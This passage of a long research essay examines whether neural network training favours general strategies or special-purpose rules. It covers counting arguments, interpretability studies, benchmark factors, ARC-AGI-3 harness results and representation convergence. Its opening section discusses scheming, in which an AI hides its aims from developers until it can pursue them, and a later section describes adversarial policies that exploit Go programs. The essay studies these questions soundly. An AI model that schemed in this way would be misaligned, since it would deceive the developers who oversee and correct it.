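The sharpest disagreements over counting have been about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers until it can pursue them. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith, who studies risks from advanced AI, discussed a version of this argument in which a very wide variety of goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme must have goals from a much smaller range.

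Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new cases than succeed, yet trained networks routinely succeed. With the handwritten digits, someone who gave all 10³⁰ answer sets equal weight would expect about 50 mistakes in 100 images, but the actual average was below two.

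This is a strong objection to any argument that gives every goal the same weight. Carlsmith's report also contains a looser argument, only that scheming is hard to rule out because many routes lead to it. Others have answered that networks generalise well today because people spent years looking for methods that avoid overfitting, whereas nobody has done the same for scheming. The experiments partly support both sides. Networks with randomly drawn weights generalised about as well as trained ones, so clever training was not essential, but the network with the wide spread of starting weights shows that the design still had to be right.

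The answer depends heavily on the measure. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 scheming goals and one honest goal fit the training data equally well.

- If every goal has equal weight, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%.
- If each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight, and every scheming goal takes 20 bits more than the honest one, the chance of a schemer is about 0.1%.
- If the honest goal takes 20 bits more instead, perhaps because human wishes are complicated, the chance of an honest system is about 1 in a billion.

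Nobody knows how many bits a real network needs to encode either kind of goal, or what share of its weight settings leads to each. Belrose and Pope's objection removes a bad reason for expecting schemers, but it doesn't measure either quantity. Nobody has measured them for general strategies either.

### Simple does not mean capable

Simplicity bias on its own favours trivial results. The monkey's most likely long outputs are strings like 010101…, and when Dingle and colleagues replaced their random grid with a simple repeating one, a large share of the inputs produced only zeros. Training has to exclude such results, and the bias then favours the simplest remaining solution, which may still be poor. A network could learn to tell cows from camels by checking for grass or sand in the background, which would work well until it was shown a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce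 shortcut reliance* argues that we should therefore be suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems. It gives the example of the Perceptron, an early single-layer network that people once hoped would master vision.

As with Branwen's memorised sums, a general method is shorter than memorised answers only when there are enough cases to cover. A multiplication table for the numbers 0 and 1 has four entries and is shorter than long multiplication, so a search with a simplicity bias would tend to find the table. The bias favours a general strategy only where a reasonably short one exists and the tasks are varied enough to make the alternatives longer.

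A strategy powerful enough for superintelligence might not be short. If the brain's inborn learning algorithm takes up 1% of the genome, it is 60 million bits long. Suppose each bit halves the algorithm's starting odds, and a rival set of rules has negligible length but an excess loss of 0.01 per example. A Bayesian learner would then need about 4 billion examples before the algorithm became more probable than the rules. Today's language models train on trillions of words, so that number is within reach. But this assumes that the excess loss stays at 0.01. If the network can keep adding rules that remove the most common errors, the excess loss shrinks and the number of examples needed grows, even as the network's score keeps improving.

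## Whether trained networks learn general strategies or special-purpose rules

Since a network's score doesn't reveal whether it has learned a general strategy or special-purpose rules, researchers look inside it for the procedure it uses or test it on cases unlike its training data. They have found general strategies in some networks, rules in others, and apparently a mixture in large language models.

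### From memorised tasks to a method

The clearest switch between special-purpose rules and general strategies appears in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023). They trained small transformers on linear regression, a problem that statisticians solved long ago. Each task has eight hidden coefficients. An output is the sum of eight input numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus some random noise. The network reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the examples before it, while its weights stay fixed.

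A network can do this well in two ways. It can memorise the coefficients of every training task and average them, giving most weight to the tasks that fit the examples so far. No method does better on the training tasks. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the coefficients from the examples and so also works on new tasks.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they moved toward ridge regression, and the decisive change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples from the same tasks brought a network closer to memorising below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

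This is good evidence of a pull toward general methods. Memorising 16,384 tasks takes 131,072 numbers, and the network had roughly 1.6 million weights, so it probably didn't switch for lack of room. Training also ended at ridge regression, the general method, even though memorising would have done slightly better on the training tasks.

A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and making the network larger raised it. Small networks trained on 1,024 tasks or fewer approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes such changes to a shifting trade-off between error and complexity, as in the free-energy calculation. But here the general method is presumably the simpler solution with the slightly larger error, so longer training favours memorising.

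*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same effect of variety in several settings, including drawing balls from urns. In the regression experiment, though, the method was general only within one family of tasks, because each new task changed only the eight coefficients of a linear function.

### Planning in a puzzle game

Planning is closer to what people usually mean by a general strategy. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) looks for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given an explicit model of the game or a planning procedure.

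Bush and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. One kind of probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network kept for a single square. It predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than a probe that received the board itself. Over the whole board, these predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and when a short route turned out to be blocked, a longer one replaced it. The researchers could steer the agent by changing the encoded plan.

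So the agent is a small example of the mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described, a network that searches through options. It also shows that training can sometimes produce a planner even though a partly formed one may be no better than none. But the design helped, because the agent's memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board and the network runs three times before each move, which suits a search that improves a plan step by step. The agent also plans in terms of squares and pushes, which would be no use for planning a journey.

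### A shared workspace in language models

Large language models handle a wide variety of tasks, so a general strategy inside one of them would mean more. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own Claude models. It borrows from a theory that the brain runs many specialised processes separately and outside awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where any of these processes can use it.

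For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model first has to identify the animal. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

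A workspace also has to serve many processes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for every question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer was the model's top answer in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

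The workspace patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and much routine work seems to bypass them. In one test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in questions about a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

These models therefore seem to combine much specialised processing with a shared format that many processes can use. A general reasoner would need such a format, but the format isn't itself a general procedure. Nearly half of even the stronger swaps failed, though some failures may come from the method, which can find only concepts that a single entry in the model's vocabulary can express. Before the study was published, two outside neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), examined it in *Does Claude possess a conscious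 global workspace?*, and their questions led Anthropic to revise parts of it.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for special-purpose rules because the general method is well known. Branwen expected large networks to find that method once memorised sums took up too much room. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and found neither a table of memorised sums nor a general method. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68, using whole numbers up to 1,000, and traced which parts of the network produced the answers. In the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the performance, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple rule.

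One neuron, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the network more likely to output a number in that range. Each such rule is weak, but several together can determine the answer. For 226 − 68, this one leaves 31 candidates. A rule that an even number minus an even number is even would cut them to 16. A rule about last digits would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a second rule about ranges could pick out 158. The real network adds the rules' effects together instead of eliminating candidates, but the result is similar.

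Disabling the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Nikankin and colleagues also examined snapshots from one model's training. In every snapshot, disabling 25 rule neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign that the rules had replaced another method or that another method was replacing them.

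This counts against the prediction that networks switch to a general procedure as the number of examples grows. But only 501,501 additions have a total of 1,000 or less, and 3,200 neurons compute them fairly well, so switching may have improved the model very little. The model also treats each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so its input doesn't separate the digits that people use when they carry. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might learn something else.

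Later work hasn't settled the question. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the case for special-purpose rules to comparisons between measurements. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites research in which models did well at ordinary addition but failed with unfamiliar symbols, and other research that found more orderly procedures. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that some studies have found separate pathways for different digits and that there is still no unified account.

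Both sides may be right, because a model could do each step of a problem by special-purpose rules and still chain the steps together in a general way. When Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they could see 21, then 42, then 49 appear in successively deeper layers of the network.

### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the positions of planets has learned the law behind their motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to estimate the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its estimates.

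In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's estimates gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

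Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with the board game Othello. Their networks learned enough about the board to usually choose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the trouble with orbits to the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network was given. Its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost exactly when it was given 100 positions (R² of about 0.998), much as Kepler had described orbits, and the force when it was given two (about 0.999).

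Two positions suit Newton's law because, over a short time step t,

next position ≈ 2 × latest position − previous position + acceleration × t²

The network's input includes both positions, so it only has to compute the acceleration and the corresponding force.

This result fits neither side's view well. The network found a compact description of orbits instead of a collection of special-purpose rules, but which description it found depended on how many past positions it was given. The version with 100 positions also predicted better, so a search that selected only for prediction would keep Kepler's ellipses, which don't describe the path of a rocket firing its engine. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's law by imposing a restriction they already knew would suit it. Their probes show only that the network encodes the force, not that it could use the law on a new problem.

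### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Special-purpose rules can be enough for superhuman play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents only to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. The opponents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help, and it also works against other superhuman programs.

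Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three repairs: training the program on positions built by hand to expose the weakness, running repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and changing the network's architecture. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents, and most of the reliable new attacks were versions of the old one.

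KataGo looks ahead with a search procedure written by its designers, so it contains a general strategy for Go. But the search relies on a network to evaluate each position, and the network seems to use patterns that hold in normal games and fail in positions that good players rarely reach. Self-play gave the program an immense amount of data but few such positions. The failed repairs suggest that adding a few groups of unusual positions to the data isn't enough to replace the patterns with a general rule.

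### One factor in benchmark scores

Detailed studies of a network's insides take time, so most evidence about the newest systems comes from tests. A model's rank on one test can be predicted fairly well from its rank on another, which would be unlikely if capability were a set of unrelated skills. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79).

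Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks AI models' benchmark scores down into independent factors and finds one large factor. A second, barely distinguishable from noise, separates out models that are good at acting over many steps but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. The title associates this profile with Claude.

Psychologists call the same pattern in human test scores the g factor. But Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this sense is a correlation between abilities. A correlation can have many causes, including when the models were released. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up.

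A collection of separate tricks could also produce a strong general factor. Suppose that each benchmark depends on 100 tricks that no other benchmark uses. Each model has its own chance of learning any given trick, independent of which others it learns, and these chances are spread evenly across models from 20% to 80%. Scores on any two benchmarks would then have a correlation of about 0.93. Models with more data and computing power would know more of everything, as Hanson would expect. The general factor is therefore good evidence of a common cause, such as scale, but weak evidence of a common mechanism.

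### ARC-AGI-3

Tasks that are new to the system are a better test of generality. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how efficiently the system plays compared with people, who can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier system scored 0.50%.

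By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported two much higher scores for OpenAI's new model. Each was obtained with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier system | Standard | 0.50% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own context management | 99.9% |

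The standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The March score shows that skill at mathematics and programming did not carry over to unfamiliar games under those conditions, but it can't show that the models lacked the ability. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness was hiding that ability. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

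The 62.7% result is the fairest comparison with March, and it shows a large and very fast gain in learning unfamiliar rules. The source of the gain is unclear because outsiders can't tell how many similar games OpenAI used in training. If the model had practised on thousands of them, the test games would be less unfamiliar to it.

The 99.9% shows that the model and its memory system can together master these games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model saturates the benchmark, but a score this close to the maximum also means that the test can no longer measure improvement. The score is also not comparable with earlier ones from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out about the popular comparison with Sol's 7.8%. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning effort, so retaining earlier work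 seems to have mattered more than extra deliberation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats even a change in what the agent sees as a change of environment.

Astra's method of play is more informative than either score. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. This behaviour counts against LeCun's claim that language models can't solve new problems without prior training, and against Ruthenis's claim that they can't build a module for a new kind of problem. But the evidence is only behavioural, since nobody has yet traced the procedure inside the network. The games are also small and quick to explore, unlike the fields where Hanson's argument is strongest.

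### When training favours one or the other

Most of these results fit the view that training tends to produce a general strategy if the tasks are varied, there is enough data to expose the errors of narrower rules, and the network has too little capacity to store all the rules easily. Otherwise, the rules work well enough that training doesn't push the network beyond them. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues also implies that varied tasks favor general strategies, and the regression, orbit and Go results all suggest that more data can't make up for a lack of variety.

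There is less evidence about the effect of capacity. In the regression experiment, larger networks needed more varied training before they switched to a general strategy. Yet frontier models are much larger than their predecessors and seem more general. Presumably the variety of their training has grown faster than their capacity to store rules, but nobody has measured the two in a way that would test this.

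Someone who expects superintelligence to be an attractor can reply that these conditions hardly matter in practice. Companies want systems that can do every kind of work, so they will keep adding tasks until general strategies work better than special-purpose rules. A system can also use such rules for low-level steps and still follow a general strategy overall. People recall 7 × 8 from memory and fall for optical illusions, but they can still do science. A language model that adds by partial rules can write out a long addition digit by digit, or write a program to do it.

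Hanson could answer that every general strategy researchers have found inside a network covers a narrow family of tasks, such as linear regression or Sokoban levels. A big enough collection of such methods would pass any test people thought of and could still fail badly elsewhere. KataGo seemed to have mastered Go until somebody trained an opponent to look for weaknesses. After a success, people can also easily conclude that the training must have been varied enough. Until researchers can predict how much variety a large network needs before it switches to a general strategy, the conditional view can fit almost any result.

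## Whether independent searches arrive at the same algorithm

If general strategies are an attractor, searches that begin in different places should end with the same kind of algorithm. Researchers have compared the results of separate searches by behaviour, internal encodings and, for a few small tasks, the procedure itself. They have found a good deal of agreement, but most of these searches shared data, designs or tools, which could make the results alike without any attractor.

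### Programs that fight over memory

Core War, a programming game from 1984, pits small programs called warriors against each other in one shared memory of 8,000 cells. A warrior attacks by writing invalid instructions into the memory, and an opponent that tries to run one crashes. The last warrior running wins. Warriors can copy themselves or rewrite their own code while they run.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, used the game to stage arms races in *Digital Red Queen*. They began each of 96 runs with a different human-written warrior and evolved a program to beat it. Each later program had to do well against all the earlier ones, including the original warrior. The language model GPT-4.1 mini made the mutations by rewriting existing programs. The search grouped programs by how many parallel processes they started and how much of the memory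 they reached, and kept the best in each group so that an odd but promising program could survive.

The team then tested the winner of each round against 317 human-written warriors it had not fought before. They measured a winner's generality as the share of these warriors that it beat or drew with, and its behaviour as the list of its 317 scores. To compare source code, they used a language model that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. Over the rounds, generality rose and the scores from different runs became more alike, but the source code stayed as varied as before.

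Programs evolved against a single opponent beat or drew with 27.9% of human warriors on average, while one program from the longer arms races did so against 84.5%.

Kumar and colleagues think the convergence in behaviour suggests a universal attractor, though a weak one. They could detect it only by pooling many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some convergence also follows automatically as programs improve. If two programs each avoid losing to 85% of opponents, at least 70% of opponents beat neither, however differently the two programs fight.

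When two of Wolfram's programs evolved against each other, they kept changing without settling. Kumar and colleagues probably got a different result partly because they kept old opponents in the contest. When programs faced ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A fell by 77%.

The same language model wrote the mutations in every run, so its biases could have pushed all the runs toward similar programs. Those biases can't explain the winners' strength, since programs the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average. They could still explain why the search found these strong programs and not others. Kumar and colleagues point out that random mutations could replace the model, but the search would be far slower because most random changes produce programs that don't work.

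### The same wrong answers

Dozens of companies train language models, which gives a larger sample of searches. Two good models will agree on most questions because both answer correctly, so their mistakes are more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

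Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. An attractor would produce this pattern, because better models would be closer to it.

A more mundane explanation is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that one wrong option attracts 75% of all mistaken answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. When two models are both wrong, they will then agree 59% of the time even if they choose independently. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, especially among the best models, because every model that gives the right answer would be marked wrong for the same choice.

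Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models, but a common origin seems much more likely than two separate searches ending so close together.

### Which inputs a network treats as alike

Models can give the same answers and still encode the world differently. A network encodes each input as a long list of numbers, and it treats inputs with similar lists as alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their encodings converge on one statistical model of reality, even if one network was trained only on pictures and another only on text.

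Huh and colleagues compared how vision and language models encode 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model encoded most similarly, then did the same for its caption with a language model. The score is the fraction of the ten that matched, so unrelated encodings would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Better language models scored higher, but only up to about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether this is strong or weak agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar encodings.

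"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for neural networks converging on similar encodings, which closely match the arguments for an attractor. Fewer encodings work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best encoding. Simplicity bias steers networks towards the simplest encoding that works.

They also showed mathematically that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together or at unrelated times. The best encoding for this task gives observations a and b a similarity that equals, apart from a constant,

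log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each by itself. If a and b each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.5%, the ratio is 50, so the network should encode them as very similar. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text, and both networks would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture.

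Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks tend to represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so comparing deeper networks gives more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues estimated the size of these effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures. After they corrected for them, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs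 are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models agree only roughly even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour for a car because there is only one other car. Among millions of pictures, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Vision and language models also continued to agree when the neighbourhood covered 1% of the collection, which is enough to group cars with cars.

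A later reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), reports that relations between inputs are similar across networks, even over the whole collection, but exact distances are much less similar. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a possible reason. In a simplified model, two networks with different training objectives learn the same order of distances, from nearest to farthest, but stretch the distances differently.

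So the best-supported claim is that capable networks sort the world into similar categories. This is some evidence for Soares's claim that different searches learn the same lessons about the world, though the lessons are rather coarse. We can infer little from it about what a network does with the categories.

Even networks of identical design can encode the same inputs differently. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of small networks from the same weights and taught them to read handwritten digits. One learned 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other did the opposite. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they gave different answers to about 3% of the test images. Their encodings differed by 0.139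 on average, on a scale where 0 means no measurable difference. In a longer test with five pairs, the difference was 0.19 after 50,000 further training steps.

These are tiny networks on one easy task, and the difference may not matter much. With 500 labelled examples per digit, a simple classifier could read the digits from either encoding almost equally well. But the difference shows that searches can arrive at the same behaviour with encodings that still depend on how they got there.

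### Adding on a circle

To compare mechanisms, researchers have to work out what procedure each network uses. The task they have studied most closely is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again after 12.

Networks often learn this by delayed generalisation, also called grokking. They first memorise the sums in their training data and fail on unseen ones, then after much more training they start getting those right too. A penalty on large weights encourages the change. Someone who stopped the training early would wrongly conclude that the search had ended at special-purpose rules.

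In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the two angles A and B. It needs a formula such as

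cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

which involves multiplying the two inputs. Researchers call this procedure the clock.

In the same year, Zhong and colleagues described a second procedure in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the network's score for a possible answer at angle C is then

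|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The second part is largest for the right answer. The first part, the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle, is the method's weakness. For 8 and 6 the distance is 0.87, but 9 and 3 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each. In a typical experiment with 59 numbers, two that are almost opposite on one circle will usually be closer together on another.

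Zhong and colleagues found that which of the two procedures a network learned changed sharply with its width and the strength of its attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure at once. If this is right, even a small, highly regular task has at least two attractors, and the network's design determines which one training reaches.

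McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both are versions of one method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In the network, each circle gives higher scores to a group of answers that are close together on it, and the right answer is the one that scores highly on every circle.

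McCracken and colleagues' formula predicts that a few circles are enough. With 59 numbers and seven circles whose spacings are random, the right answer has at least a 99% chance of beating every wrong one by a tenth of its own score. With 590 numbers, nine circles would do. In trained networks, the number of circles did grow this slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of how many numbers there were.

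Several of the same researchers then went further, concluding in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, the first-layer activity for a given circle formed the flat disc that comes from adding two points, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of its variation. However, a network that received its two inputs side by side instead of added together formed a doughnut shape in four dimensions, so the network's design still affected the encoding.

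Whether all these networks share one mechanism depends partly on how loosely the mechanism is described. Any two networks that add correctly are the same at some level of description. McCracken and colleagues' description is more useful because it predicts how many circles a network will have. It is also hard to tell whether the networks themselves differ or only researchers' accounts of them. For example, two teams reported different procedures for networks trained under identical conditions to combine permutations (reorderings of a list).

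Modular addition is also a favourable case for convergence, because the numbers form a circle and a network only has to find that structure. Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they studied relied on hundreds of partial rules for ordinary arithmetic. There are far more ways to put together such a collection of rules, so separate searches are less likely to arrive at the same one.

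### Searching for learning rules

Some searches look for learning algorithms themselves, which brings them closer to the simple core that Byrnes expects. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google built AutoML-Zero, which started from empty programs and evolved them using basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, as well as refinements that people already used, such as averaging a network's weights over time.

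Here an evolutionary search and human engineers arrived at similar methods. Because they search so differently, this is better evidence of convergence than a resemblance between two companies' language models. But people had chosen the operations the evolutionary search could use and divided each program into one part that predicts and another that learns. They could also recognise a familiar method far more easily than an unfamiliar one that worked equally well.

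In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning rule that a computer had discovered from the experience of many agents in many environments. It outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. So if learning rules do have an attractor, the human designers had not yet reached it. But one successful search can't show that an attractor exists, because that would require several separate searches to find equivalent rules.

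### Common ancestry

AI systems may resemble each other because they have common origins. Companies train on many of the same web pages, use variants of the same architecture and hire people who have read the same papers. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for humanlike systems, and that designs suited to existing computer chips have an advantage.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers split one network into two copies partway through training, then trained them separately. For a large image classifier, the copies had to share only about the first 20% of training to end in the same valley of low error.

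*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that untrained networks of the same architectures have almost no similarity, so architecture alone can't explain the similarity between trained ones. But it also says that today's large models can't have completely independent training data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that similar encodings may ultimately come from structure in the data. That would support the attractor view if the structure belongs to the world. But data from the web also reflect what people choose to photograph and write about, and networks learn those choices along with the structure of the world.

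Another weakness of comparing finished models is that researchers mostly see successes, because developers abandon training runs that go badly. Agreement among the successes suggests that good solutions are alike, but the size of their basin of attraction depends on how many searches reach those solutions. If 90 runs out of 100 fail in different ways and the other 10 find the same algorithm, those 10 will look like strong evidence of an attractor, even though its basin covers only a tenth of the starting points.

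A better experiment would use simulated worlds, where researchers control everything that two searches have in common:

1. They would build a world with fixed laws and varied tasks, and give each search its own sensors and its own stretch of experience. One might receive images and another a list of distances.
2. They would draw the network designs at random from a wide range, and use evolution for some and gradient descent for others. No search could use a pretrained model, even to suggest mutations.
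3. Some pairs of searches would share data, some a design, some both and some neither.
4. They would count every run, including the failures.
5. They would compare the results on unfamiliar tasks, then change the internal activity of each network to check whether the same procedure was at work.

If pairs that shared neither data nor design were almost as alike as pairs that shared both, common ancestry could not explain much of the similarity. If the similarity mostly disappeared, ancestry would be the more likely cause. The experiment should also include worlds with different laws, because an encoding ought to change with the laws, while a general strategy for learning them should stay much the same.

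A partial version would be fairly cheap to run in Core War. Researchers could run Kumar and colleagues' method with language models from several developers, and with random mutations in a smaller memory, where they are more likely to work. If the winners still came to behave alike, GPT-4.1 mini's habits would no longer be a good explanation for the similarity.

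## What evolution shows

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human beings. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and David Chalmers, a philosopher, both argue that people should therefore be able to build a machine of similar intelligence. Moravec compares the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) restates the argument in terms of the space of algorithms. A blind search found an algorithm for human-level intelligence, the argument goes, so finding one can't be extremely difficult. But one success shows only that the search can work. To support the attractor view, evolution would have to reach intelligence from many starting points, and we can observe it on only one planet.

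### Crows, elephants and octopuses

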